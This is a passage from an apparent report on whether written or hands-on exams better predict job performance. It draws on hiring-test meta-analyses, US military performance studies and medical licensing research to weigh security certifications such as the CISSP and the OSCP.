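A second correction, for *range restriction*, caused most of the problems. Range restriction lowers a correlation when the people studied differ little in their scores. Suppose a company tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the best scores, and that scores would correlate at 0.50 with job performance among all 200. The company can observe the performance of only the 100 it hired. Their scores have just 60% of the original spread, and the correlation among them is about 0.33. Similarly, height matters a great deal for getting into a professional basketball league, but it is a much weaker predictor of who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

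If researchers know how much the spread has shrunk, they can reverse the effect. Let U be the spread among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. Then

corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

In the example, U is 1 / 0.60, or 1.67, and the formula takes 0.33 back to 0.50.

Sackett and colleagues accepted this formula but objected to the values of U that researchers put into it. About 80% of the studies in a typical meta-analysis are concurrent, meaning that they test a company's existing staff. The company had not given these people the test before, so it could not have used their scores to hire them. It may have hired them after an interview, but interview ratings and test scores correlate only partly. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around 0.50. At that level, hiring the better half of the interviewees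 reduces the spread of test scores only to 92% of its original value, so a fair correction would raise the measured correlation by less than 10%.

Researchers had taken large correction factors for range restriction (U) from the few studies that tested applicants and applied them to every study in their meta-analyses. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests, 78% of the studies had tested current staff. The correction factor came from a small subset of studies, more than half of which had estimated it from the company's overall hiring rate, as if the test alone had decided who got the job. Correcting for range restriction and for unreliable measures of job performance raised the correlation between test scores and performance from an observed 0.29 to 0.62.

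Job knowledge tests were a worse case, because Dye and colleagues had no data on range restriction. They assumed that every employer had hired the top half of its applicants on the test, using numbers from an earlier paper that were hypothetical figures to illustrate the arithmetic. That assumption alone raised the estimate from 0.40 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues dropped it and kept the 0.40, reasoning that when nobody knows the right correction, a slight underestimate is safer than a large overestimate. They admitted that they had made the same mistake in their own research and taught it to their students.

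They also tested how much this caution could have lowered their estimates. They assumed that every employer had hired only the top 5% of applicants on some other method that correlated at 0.50 with the test, the highest average correlation they thought plausible. The estimated correlation with job performance then rose from 0.40 to 0.44 for job knowledge tests and from 0.33 to 0.36 for work samples.

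### The critics' replies

O'Shea and Luscombe, writing for SIOP, the American professional society for the field, called the argument convincing. Several other psychologists disagreed, and their replies focused on cognitive ability tests, whose estimated validity had dropped from 0.51 to 0.31.

Oh, Le and Roth described conditions under which range restriction has a real effect among current staff. Roth had earlier recalculated the work-sample figure without correcting for range restriction, because the studies gave too little information. In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues agreed that such conditions exist, but only if the original hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the test and the employer hires no more than one applicant in ten. They thought it implausible that the average study in these meta-analyses met both conditions.

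Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that employers select on ability even when they use no test. Interviews and degree requirements favour people who reason well, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability, so the staff in any one job are more alike in ability than the applicants were. This is reasonable, but part of the sorting happens before anyone applies. An employer who wants to know how well a test will work on her applicants has to consider the people who actually apply, who are already partly sorted.

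The critics' strongest evidence came from *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023). In an older meta-analysis of clerical jobs, the average observed correlation was 0.23 in studies of applicants and 0.21 in studies of current staff. If range restriction had affected only the applicant studies, their correlation should have been clearly lower. This result counts against Sackett and colleagues but does not refute them, because restriction among applicants is large only when the employer used the scores to hire, and some studies collect the scores without using them.

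The outcome of this argument matters less for choosing between written and practical tests than its intensity suggests. Neither side offered a different estimate for job knowledge tests or work samples. If the critics are right, both estimates are somewhat too low, and which one is further off would depend on what employers checked when they first hired. A company that asked technical questions at interview would have reduced the variation in knowledge among the people it hired more than the variation in manual skill, so the estimate for the written test would be further below its true value.

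Cucina and Hayes pointed out that an employer who replaces ability tests with a job knowledge test is still unintentionally testing ability. They estimated the average correlation between the two at 0.50. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between work samples and ability, and military data corrected for range restriction suggested 0.48. Some of the predictive power of both formats therefore comes from general reasoning rather than the specific knowledge or skill being tested. When Roth and colleagues added a work sample to an ability test, the combined validity rose by only 0.06, though they could not correct that figure for range restriction.

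### What the difference is worth

The newer estimates reverse the order of 1998, as the table shows.

| | Job knowledge tests | Work-sample tests |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Schmidt and Hunter | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Studies behind the newer estimate | 59 | 54 |
| People in those studies | 3,965 | 10,469 |
| Observed correlation | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| After correcting for unreliable criteria | 0.40 | 0.33 |
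| With the most range restriction that Sackett and colleagues find plausible | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The formula from the argument over false certainty converts these correlations into probabilities an employer can use. Someone who scores in the top half on a job knowledge test (r = 0.40) has a 63% chance of also being in the top half on job performance. For a work sample (r = 0.33), the chance is 61%.

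If an employer hired at random, 50% of hires would be good workers. Using either test adds 11 to 13 good workers per hundred hires, and the difference between the tests is about two. The older figures also differed by only two points, at 68% for work samples and 66% for knowledge tests. The choice matters more to an employer who hires only the top tenth of scorers. Her hires will on average perform 0.70 standard deviations above the typical applicant if she uses the knowledge test, and 0.58 if she uses the work sample. That is a real advantage for the knowledge test if the correlations are right and both tests cost the same, and a practical test usually costs a good deal more.

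### Comparing two separate sets of studies

The lead of knowledge tests is uncertain because the two estimates come from different studies of different people in different jobs. Rankings made this way can be wrong. Sackett and colleagues give an example from their earlier research on assessment centres, where candidates spend a day or more on simulated work exercises. Separate meta-analyses put cognitive ability tests ahead of assessment centres, with validities of 0.51 and 0.37. In studies where the same people took both and the results were compared with the same performance ratings, assessment centres led by 0.44 to 0.22. Most studies that compare written and hands-on tests in this way come from the armed forces.

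The age of the studies could account for the whole gap. Every study of job knowledge tests here dates from 1993 or before. The work-sample studies published up to 1982 had an observed correlation of 0.31 and a corrected one of 0.40, the same as for job knowledge tests, and only the later ones lowered the average. Newer studies of cognitive ability tests also show lower validity than the old ones. Sackett and colleagues repeat one possible explanation, that jobs now involve more teamwork and supervisors rate people on it. If validity has fallen for all types of test, new studies of job knowledge tests might find a figure near the newer work-sample one of 0.31.

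The true validity of both tests also varies across settings, with a standard deviation that Sackett and colleagues estimate at 0.13 for job knowledge tests and 0.09 for work samples. If the two varied independently, the work sample would be the better predictor in about one setting in three. An employer can't tell from the averages which test would predict better in her workplace.

Of the 54 work-sample studies, 53 tested people who already had the job. Dye and colleagues did not report how many of their studies did. Current staff have less reason to try hard on a test that won't affect them, and they have been learning the work on the job. Longer service may raise both their test scores and their job ratings, which would make a test look more useful for choosing newcomers than it is. Certification candidates, by contrast, have paid for the exam and often studied for months, so few of them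 will fail for lack of effort.

Measuring job performance is a harder problem. Cucina and Hayes object that supervisors' ratings are influenced by office politics and by how much of the work a supervisor sees. They reanalysed an older set of data and found that ability tests correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on performance tests, in which people are scored as they carry out job tasks. They were responding to a 2023 article in which Sackett and colleagues treated ratings and hands-on tests as measures of two kinds of performance. A hands-on test measures what someone can do at full effort for a short time under observation, while a rating is closer to what the person does over an ordinary year. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction is so clear, because people who know that their results are only for research may not try their hardest on a hands-on test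 either.

Security work requires both maximum performance, as in responding to a break-in, and typical performance, as in installing updates every week for years. A day-long practical exam tests maximum performance, so it should predict how well someone responds to a break-in better than how reliably they install updates. The 0.33 correlation for work samples comes largely from supervisors' ratings, so it may understate how well practical exams predict performance in jobs where emergencies matter most.

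None of the jobs in these meta-analyses closely matches security work. The nearest that Roth and colleagues mention is computer troubleshooting, which they place fourth on a five-step scale of complexity, and they found no clear trend in validity along that scale. Certificates also carry less information than the scores in these studies, because an employer sees only a pass. Reducing the scores to pass or fail cuts a correlation of 0.40 to 0.32 if half the candidates pass, and to 0.28 if only a fifth pass. These figures assume that everyone without the certificate took the exam and failed, but many applicants never took it, and these studies don't show how certificate holders compare with them.

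## Military studies that tested the same people on paper and on equipment

In the 1980s, the US armed forces ran large studies that gave the same people a written test and a practical one, in jobs from air traffic control to tank crew. This avoids the main weakness of the meta-analyses, which compared different people in different jobs. None of the military jobs was in computer security, but these studies come closer than any others to a direct comparison of the two kinds of exam.

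### Why the Defense Department wanted a hands-on benchmark

After the United States ended conscription in 1973, the services had to rely on volunteers, whom they screened with a multiple-choice entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. In 1980 the Defense Department told Congress that it had been converting the scores with a faulty formula since 1976. The error had inflated the results of weaker applicants, and about 250,000 people had enlisted who would not normally have qualified. Congress wanted to know how this had affected job performance, and the department could not answer. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the services had largely assumed that entrance scores were linked to job performance.

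Until then, the services had checked the entrance test against grades from technical training schools, which came mostly from written tests. Using one set of written tests to justify another was unlikely to satisfy a sceptical Congress, so in 1980 the department started the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement project. Researchers from all four services watched people carry out tasks from their jobs. They called these work-sample tests "hands-on tests" and judged every other measure against them. More than 15,000 troops supplied data, and the project had cost almost $28 million by September 1989.

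The project's designers chose to measure how well a person can do the job, rather than how well they do it day to day. They left out motivation because the entrance test was never meant to measure it. The hands-on test was the benchmark because of this choice, and a person who did well on it could still be careless or unreliable at work.

### Choosing 15 tasks out of 800

The initial task list for an Army job had about 800 entries, but a hands-on test had room for only about 15. The National Research Council describes how the Army narrowed the list. Three experts in the job removed tasks that first-term soldiers did not usually perform or that new equipment had made obsolete, which cut the list by about half. The research team then dropped rare tasks and kept 150. Another 15 experts ranked these by their importance in a European war, grouped similar ones together and estimated how many soldiers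 in a group of ten could do each. The team used those judgements to choose 30 tasks, 15 of them suitable for hands-on testing. The written test covered all 30, twice as many as the hands-on test.

Time and danger also affected what the practical tests included. The Marine Corps estimated that its full test of infantry tactics would take 368 minutes, two-thirds of it spent digging a fighting hole, so it cut the digging. Only the Marines kept any live firing. To test whether a rifleman could lead a platoon past artillery, an examiner described the situation and the rifleman moved chips across a model of the terrain. A practical test of a mostly mental task can therefore be much like an oral exam.

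The National Research Council's committee wanted the services to draw tasks at random within categories, because only then could they state a margin of error when generalising from the test to the whole job. The services mostly let experts choose, because they feared that a random draw would miss essential tasks and look arbitrary to officers. But the experts disagreed considerably about what mattered in a job, and the council admitted to "some uneasiness" about how well the tests represented the work. The same doubt applies to a hacking exam, where someone has to choose which machines represent the work.

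### Scoring each step

Each task became a list of 10 to 150 steps, and a trained observer marked whether each step was done correctly. For a rifleman inspecting a grenade launcher, the steps included pointing the weapon down range, setting the selector to safe and checking for ammunition. The task score was usually the proportion of steps done correctly.

The Navy tested machinist's mates, who run a ship's engines, in a real engine room. In one task, the examiner announced a loss of oil pressure and the sailor had to work through the emergency procedure. Because the examiner couldn't see whether the sailor had read a gauge, the sailor touched it and told the examiner what he had found. Jet engine mechanics had to look up the procedure in the technical manual, as they must at work.

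If a candidate got a step wrong, the examiner corrected it if that was easy and let the candidate continue. An OSCP candidate who cannot get into a standalone machine gets no such help and also loses the chance to earn the privilege escalation points.

The examiners were experienced service members or veterans. Those in the Air Force had one to two weeks of training and agreed almost perfectly, with a median correlation of 0.97 between scorers. In the Navy, two examiners watched 26 machinist's mates carry out 11 tasks, and the correlation between their total scores was 0.99. This agreement is better explained by the detailed checklists, which leave little room for opinion, than by examiners copying one another. People who mark essays have to judge quality, and they disagree more. The National Research Council thought some examiners had probably adjusted their marks to match in the cramped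 engine room, but the Marine Corps found similarly high agreement at two separate camps.

Scoring against a list of correct steps partly answers the objection that practical exams depend on the scorer's judgement. It works best when the job has an approved procedure that examiners can turn into steps. An attacker can get into a computer in many ways, so OffSec cannot write a single list and relies mainly on proof of the result.

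### Variation from task to task

The choice of tasks caused far more error than the choice of examiner. In the Navy study, a single task had a reliability of 0.19, and all 11 together had a reliability of 0.72. About three-quarters of the variation that affected the sailors' ranking came from different sailors doing well on different tasks. A sailor who handled an oil-pressure alarm perfectly might do badly on the next task in the same room. The Navy's analysts estimated that it would take 18 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.80.

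The Marine Corps found the same pattern among its infantrymen. Their scores correlated at about 0.90 when they took the same test twice, but at 0.78 when they took a second version with different tasks. Across the services, median reliability ranged from 0.75 in the Air Force to 0.87 in the Marine Corps.

These figures surprised some members of the committee, who had expected 10 to 15 tasks to be far too few. The council thought those members would probably have been right if examiners had scored each task only as a pass or fail, because a score built from dozens of steps carries much more information. An OSCP standalone machine yields little more than two results, so six of them should give an examiner less information than six military tasks.

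The reliability of 0.72 applies when the Navy ranks sailors who have all done the same tasks. It falls to 0.65 when the Navy judges each sailor against a fixed pass mark, because the difficulty of the chosen tasks then matters too. Certificates also depend on a fixed standard. ISC2's software allows for the difficulty of each question when it estimates a candidate's ability, while OffSec gives every standalone machine 20 points.

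### The Air Force's search for a substitute

A hands-on test took four to eight hours per person and needed a trained examiner, so the services wanted a cheaper substitute. In *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance*, Laue, Teachout and Harville (1992) compared possible substitutes using 1,491 Air Force personnel in their first enlistment, who worked in eight jobs, including jet engine mechanic, radio operator and personnel specialist.

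Besides the hands-on test, most of the airmen took an interview test, in which they stood beside the equipment and explained how to do a task, pointing at tools but not using the manual. In four of the jobs, they also took a multiple-choice job knowledge test on the same tasks as the other two tests. The researchers collected training school grades and asked the airmen and their supervisors to fill in three rating forms, which covered single tasks, broad areas of the job and overall proficiency. The table gives each measure's correlation with the hands-on score, corrected for range restriction.

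| Substitute | Mean correlation with hands-on score | Range across jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Interview test | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Job knowledge test (four jobs) | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Training school grade | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Supervisors' ratings (three forms) | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.59 |
| Self-ratings (three forms) | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.58 |

The interview test came closest to the hands-on test, but it cost as much to develop and still needed an examiner for each person. The written test was the best of the cheap substitutes, well ahead of training grades and ratings.

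None of the correlations with the hands-on tests reached 0.90, the level that two earlier reviewers of the project, Wigdor and Green, had suggested as a first sign that one measure could replace another. That standard was very strict because the Air Force's hands-on tests had a median reliability of 0.75, so even a flawless substitute could correlate with them at only about 0.87, or somewhat more after the correction for range restriction. The interview test's correlation of 0.73 was below that ceiling too, and the written test's 0.59 was much further below it.

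In the four jobs with a written test, Laue and colleagues combined every measure except the interview to predict the hands-on score. This left between 30% and 73% of the variation unexplained.

The cheap measures together left the least variation unexplained for precision measurement equipment specialists, who maintain and calibrate test instruments. The written test's highest correlation, 0.80, must also come from this job, because that correlation alone accounts for 64% of the variation, and in the other three jobs all the cheap measures together accounted for less than 45%. The other three correlations were all close to 0.53. Laue and colleagues suggested that technical work with detailed manuals may suit this kind of testing, though they called the idea highly speculative. If they were right, a written exam might track practical skill better in technical security jobs than in most of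 the jobs the military studied, but the support for this is slim because it comes from only one job out of four.

The low figures for supervisors' ratings fit the rest of the Air Force data. Scores on the hands-on, interview and written tests tended to rise and fall together with training grades, while supervisors' ratings formed a separate group and self-ratings another. Ratings and hands-on tests evidently measure different things. The Army's results suggest that ratings may reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which employers also care about.

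### Written tests in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps

The National Research Council collected similar comparisons from the other three services. Correlations between written and hands-on scores ranged from 0.35 for Army vehicle mechanics to 0.61 for Marine machine-gunners, with most between 0.40 and 0.57. Unlike the Air Force's figures, these are not corrected for range restriction. Correcting for the imperfect reliability of both tests would raise the correlation for machinist's mates from 0.43 to about 0.55. In all nine Army jobs, written scores correlated more strongly with hands-on scores than job performance ratings did.

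John Hunter, co-author of the 1984 and 1998 reviews of hiring methods, had argued for a much closer link. He assumed that knowing how to do a job and being able to do it are much the same, and he estimated the correlation between job knowledge and work samples at up to 0.80. The council pointed out that he reached this figure only after large corrections for unreliability and range restriction, which rest on strong assumptions. Hunter's figure estimates how closely knowledge and skill would correlate if researchers could measure both perfectly across a full range of people. An employer has one imperfect score for each applicant, so the lower, observed correlations are a better guide to how often she will be wrong.

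The council concluded that, by a strict standard, written and hands-on tests are not interchangeable. It also considered the link between them strong compared with the alternatives, and strong enough for some uses. For example, the services could use written tests to check whether the entrance test worked, provided that this led to the same decisions about whom to enlist and where to place them.

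It had two main objections to written tests as measures of performance. They don't test whether someone can carry out a task, and they reward skill with words and with choosing among listed answers, which the job may not need. The data support the second objection. In the Air Force, the entrance test correlated at 0.52 with the job knowledge test but at only 0.30 with the hands-on test. The entrance test also predicted written scores better than hands-on scores in all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs that the council compared. Some of this advantage may reflect reasoning that the jobs require, but some probably comes from the entrance and written tests both being multiple-choice.

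The gap between racial groups was also larger on the written test. On average, Black personnel scored 0.78 standard deviations below nonminority personnel on the job knowledge test and 0.36 below on the hands-on test. The council warned that the data were limited. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a written exam with a pass mark will exclude more Black candidates than a practical exam of the same overall difficulty, and differences in job performance may not justify the additional exclusions.

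### What a moderate correlation does to 100 people

Tank crewmen's written and hands-on scores correlated at 0.47, close to the middle of the figures from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The table shows where 100 people would fall if they took both tests and their scores followed the usual bell curve, with counts rounded to whole people.

| | Bottom 25 hands-on | Middle 50 hands-on | Top 25 hands-on |
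|---|---|---|---|
| **Top 25 written** | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| **Middle 50 written** | 11 | 28 | 11 |
| **Bottom 25 written** | 12 | 11 | 2 |

An employer who hires the 25 people with the best written scores gets 12 of the 25 best hands-on performers and only two of the weakest. Picking at random would give her about six of each. The written test is therefore useful for hiring a group.

In the table, 13 of the 25 best hands-on performers miss the cut on the written test, and two of them are in its bottom quarter. About half of the 100 people land in different bands on the two tests. Someone who fails the written exam therefore learns little about whether she could do the tasks.

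A second practical test would also misplace some people. Two versions of the Marine Corps practical test correlated at 0.78, which means that 16 or 17 of the top 25 people on one version would be in the top 25 on the other. The written test finds 12 of the top 25 on the practical test. It therefore misses about four or five more people than a second practical test would, rather than the 13 that the table seems to show. This comparison assumes a practical test as reliable as the Marine Corps one, which took hours and included dozens of scored units.

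### How far the results apply to security exams

The written tests in these studies covered the same tasks as the hands-on tests, often step by step. The CISSP and the OSCP cover largely different subjects, so the scores of people who took both would probably correlate less than 0.47. A fairer comparison with the military studies would be to give people who took the OSCP a written exam on penetration testing.

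The people tested were also unusually alike. They were in their first term of service, and most had attended the same technical school for their job and worked from the same manuals. They had learned the theory along with the practice. Security workers come from degree programs, help desks, the military and self-study. Some have read a great deal without ever touching a live system, while others have worked on live systems but read little. Such people would weaken the link between written and practical scores. But a wider range of ability usually raises the correlation, so the net effect is hard to predict.

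The military studies covered entry-level jobs and equipment the services used in the 1980s. The correct way to clear a rifle or restart an oil pump was written down and changed slowly. A security analyst faces an opponent who is trying to do something the manual does not cover, and the software the analyst protects may change several times a year. A checklist of approved steps would miss much of that work, and a multiple-choice question might too. The military results apply best to routine security tasks, such as configuring a firewall or restoring a server from backup, which have a known procedure that an observer can check.

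## Medical licensing: written papers, clinical exams and later outcomes

The military researchers judged written tests by how closely they matched hands-on ones, so their results cannot show which kind better predicts a person's later work. Medicine provides better evidence on this question because many doctors take both a written and a practical exam to qualify for a licence or a specialist post, and hospitals and regulators then record deaths, complaints and disciplinary action for years. These records do not depend on one supervisor's opinion. But medicine differs a good deal from computer security, since doctors share a long training and have patients who can complain, so the records are evidence about the two exam formats, not about any security certificate.

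### Miller's four levels

Medical educators often sort exams with a scale that the psychologist George Miller proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). Its levels are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". A doctor may know the signs of heart failure, know how to tell it from pneumonia, and show how by examining an actor in front of an examiner, but still not do it with real patients on a busy night.

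A written exam such as the CISSP tests the two lower levels. A question about file permissions tests "knows", and a question that describes a breach and asks for the best response tests "knows how". A practical exam such as the OSCP tests "shows how", because candidates break into machines that OffSec built for the exam, under its supervision. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, explains that "does" concerns normal practice and that assessors measure it by collecting information at work. The US Defense Department's on-the-job qualification for security staff is one such assessment.

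Miller thought that no single assessment method could cover medical practice and that each level of his pyramid needed its own, as *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) recounts. The order of the levels therefore doesn't mean that a practical exam is better than a written one. Only data on outcomes can show whether a "shows how" exam is better than a "knows" exam at predicting what doctors do.

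### Written scores and patient deaths

Foreign-trained doctors who want to practise in the United States must pass a written paper called Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), John Norcini and colleagues linked the scores of about 2,500 of these doctors to about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and between hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 4% lower mortality. Everyone in the study had passed, and this narrower range of scores probably weakened the link.

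Norcini's team later repeated the analysis with 196,881 Pennsylvania hospital stays, this time including doctors trained in the United States. The odds of death were 5.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's average USMLE score. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed these records with a method that separates the influence of the doctor from that of the hospital. After exclusions, they had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 12% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between doctors accounted for about 5%. Each standard deviation increase in exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% interval, 1% to 11%).

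About 2.7% of these patients died, so a 6% reduction in the odds means roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference in each patient's risk is small, but it adds up to a substantial number of deaths across a health service.

This does not show that studying harder for the exam would save those patients, because doctors with high scores may get jobs in better hospitals. Abulela and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients each hospital treated but not for factors such as nurse staffing. In the same model, patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a larger difference than the one associated with a full standard deviation on the exam. The researchers also work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam. Still, two analyses using different methods reached nearly the same figure, so written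 exams probably measure more than the ability to pass exams.

### Complaints against Canadian doctors

Norcini and Abulela had no practical exam to compare, but *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) covers both written and practical exams. The study followed, until 2005, the 3,424 doctors who sat Canada's national clinical exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. Over their first 2 to 12 years of practice, 17.1% had at least one complaint that the regulator upheld after an investigation.

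The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 "key feature" problems. A key feature problem describes a patient and asks only about the decisions where a doctor's mistake could do harm. Markers give credit according to the quality of the answer and count harmful actions as well as omissions. In the clinical exam, each candidate saw 20 short cases with actors as patients. Doctors observed most of these and used a checklist to score history-taking and physical examination. In three or four cases, they also scored communication, for example when a patient refused treatment for a terminal illness. After the encounters, candidates wrote short answers on diagnosis and management, which made up the problem-solving score.

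The table shows how much the rate of upheld complaints rose when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower, after adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training. A value of 1.00 means no relation.

| Score | Reliability | Any upheld complaint | Complaint about quality of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Written: key feature problems | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
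| Written: whole exam | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| Clinical: history and examination | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Clinical: problem solving | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Clinical: communication | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Clinical: whole exam | 0.77 | 1.19 | 1.06 |

Overall, the written exam predicted complaints better than the clinical one. Two of the three clinical scores had no relation to complaints, including complaints about the quality of care. The communication score did predict them. After adjustment for the key feature score, doctors in the bottom quarter on communication accounted for a further 9.2% of upheld complaints. Overall scores on the written and clinical exams correlated at 0.40, or 0.47 after correction for unreliability, which is close to the military figures.

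Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the key feature problems did well because their writers chose the points where doctors tend to go wrong, while the clinical checklists covered everything. If so, what the exam asked mattered more than whether candidates wrote or performed their answers. A written security exam could do the same. For example, it could describe a server that has begun sending customer records to an unknown address, ask for the candidate's first two actions, and deduct marks for wiping the evidence.

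Complaints are an incomplete measure of a doctor's work. Most of them concerned communication, so a communication score has an advantage in predicting them. The researchers counted years in practice, not patients seen, so a busy doctor could collect more complaints without being worse. Surgeons had 2.4 times the complaint rate of medical specialists, a bigger difference than any exam score made. A penetration tester who misses a serious weakness may never receive a complaint, because the client does not know about the weakness.

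### Sanctions against British doctors

In the largest direct comparison, practical exams predicted later sanctions better than written papers did. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, matched exam marks to the public register of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, and looked for any sanction from a warning to removal from the register. The exam for family doctors has a written paper of 200 mainly multiple-choice questions, taken by 27,561 doctors in the data, and a practical part with 13 simulated consultations, taken by 17,365. The exam for hospital physicians has two written papers and a clinical exam. Wakeford and colleagues used only each doctor's first attempt, because marks from later attempts are harder to interpret.

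In a randomly chosen pair of family doctors, one sanctioned and one not, the sanctioned doctor had the lower mark about 67% of the time on the written paper and 71% of the time on the practical exam. Each exam helped predict sanctions even when the other was taken into account. In a model that included both, the odds of a sanction were about nine times as high for a doctor near the bottom of the practical exam (the 2.5th percentile) as for one near the top (the 97.5th), and about three times as high for the same gap on the written paper.

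For hospital physicians, the ratio was 7.0 for the clinical exam, 2.2 for the first written paper and 3.4 for the second. A doctor near the bottom of both written papers would have about 7.5 times the odds of a doctor near the top of both, so the two papers together were about as informative as the clinical exam.

The practical exams' advantage also shrinks when similar doctors are compared. Wakeford and colleagues split the sample by sex, place of training and, for British graduates, ethnicity. Within these groups, sanctioned family doctors scored on average 0.52 standard deviations below their peers on the written paper and 0.53 below on the practical one. For hospital physicians, the gaps were 0.49 and 0.48 on the written papers and 0.41 on the clinical exam. Much of the practical exams' advantage therefore seems to come from differences between the groups. Men who trained abroad, for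 example, had more sanctions than average and scored especially low in the simulated consultations. Those consultations may pick up real gaps in communication that later cause trouble, or examiners, patients and the regulator may share some of the same prejudices, which cannot affect a machine-marked paper in the same way. We cannot separate these explanations using the register.

Timing also complicates the findings. Of the 423 sanctioned family doctors who took the written paper, only 162 took it at least two years before the sanction, and 74 took it two or more years after. Wakeford and colleagues still conclude that poor exam performance comes before the sanction, partly because the doctors who took the paper long after a sanction did somewhat better than the rest.

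Sanctions are also rare. In the simple model for the written paper alone, a family doctor at the 2.5th percentile had about a 4% chance of a sanction during the study. The exams can identify a group with higher risk, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular doctor will be sanctioned.

The Canadian and British results differ on which format is better, but in both, each kind of exam added something to the other. Both also suggest that much of the value of practical exams comes from showing how a doctor behaves with a patient. The OSCP's report tests whether candidates can explain their work in writing, but the exam doesn't test how they behave with clients.

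### Why the United States dropped its clinical exam

From 2004, American medical students had to pass a practical exam called Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they examined and diagnosed actors playing patients. It took a full day, and candidates had to travel to one of six cities. The exam's sponsors, the National Board of Medical Examiners and the Federation of State Medical Boards, suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic. That May, they planned to bring back an appreciably better version within 12 to 18 months. On 26 January 2021, they announced that they had abandoned the plan (USMLE, 2021).

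Students and doctors had opposed the exam long before the pandemic. Wakeford and colleagues describe a petition with 16,000 signatures supporting a paper that called for its abolition. The paper objected to the cost and to the lack of evidence that the exam had improved patient safety or public trust. The Texas Medical Association's *USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam Eliminated* lists the financial and logistical burden on students among the association's reasons for wanting the exam gone. Cynthia Ciccotelli, a student on the board of the American Academy of Family Physicians, told Mitchell (2021), in *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, that students felt their schools already tested them adequately.

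Ciccotelli's objection concerns the purpose of a national exam. A review of the research, *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, argues that licensing exams should be shown to add value beyond other forms of assessment. A national clinical exam could be valid and still add little if every school already runs a good one. But schools have an interest in passing their own students, and an outside exam is a check on that, which is why some educators regretted the loss of a common measure of bedside skill.

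Some data supported the case for the exam. A study that Wakeford and colleagues cite found that the exam's scores for gathering information from patients predicted how supervisors later rated new doctors' history-taking and physical examination. Tamblyn and colleagues had also shown that a similar exam could predict complaints, though only through its communication score.

In a recorded conversation that USMLE (2021) released about the decision, David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said no single factor had decided it, and named the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the exam's value. The sponsors did not say that the exam had failed to measure clinical skill. Chris Feddock, whose organisation ran the exam, said it was hard to move online because of unreliable connections, the logistics of supervision and the difficulty of giving all candidates equal access. The sponsors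 kept some computer-based case simulations and added questions on communication to another paper, but admitted that these did not replace what they had dropped.

The decision is therefore weak evidence of how well practical exams predict later outcomes, though it does show that they are expensive to run and hard to defend politically. The practical obstacles are also smaller in security. A hacking exam needs no actors or physical contact, and OffSec already examines people at home.

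### One case predicts the next poorly

Cost only partly explains the weakness of short practical exams. Success on one case also predicts little about success on the next, a problem medical educators call *case specificity*. For example, a student who takes an excellent history from a man with chest pain may do badly ten minutes later with a feverish child. The Navy found the same problem among its machinist's mates, and Linn, in *Educational Assessment*, discusses a similar one in performance tests for schools.

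Several studies have measured how much of the variation in practical exam scores comes from differences between students. In *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, the share was only 4.8%, perhaps because the students had all received similar training. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* reports 22% for an exam in Heidelberg, where the choice of station accounted for 21% and the assessors for about 10%. As with the Navy's tests, the Heidelberg exam was more reliable for ranking students (0.65) than for judging them against a fixed standard (0.53).

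The term "case specificity" may misidentify the source of inconsistent scores. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Canadian key feature exams taken by 6,342 graduating students. About 80% of the error came from inconsistency between questions on the same case. If the problem were simply that knowledge of one disease didn't carry over to another, students should have been consistent within a case and inconsistent between cases. For a fixed amount of testing time, reliability was highest with two or three questions per case and lowest with one, though it only ranged from 0.54 to 0.58. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, similarly question whether the phenomenon reflects how doctors think or is a product of imprecise measurement.

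Under either explanation, exam designers can address the problem in much the same way, by collecting more observations. However, Norman and colleagues studied written cases, and the results may differ for a full consultation or a hacking task.

### How many tasks an exam needs

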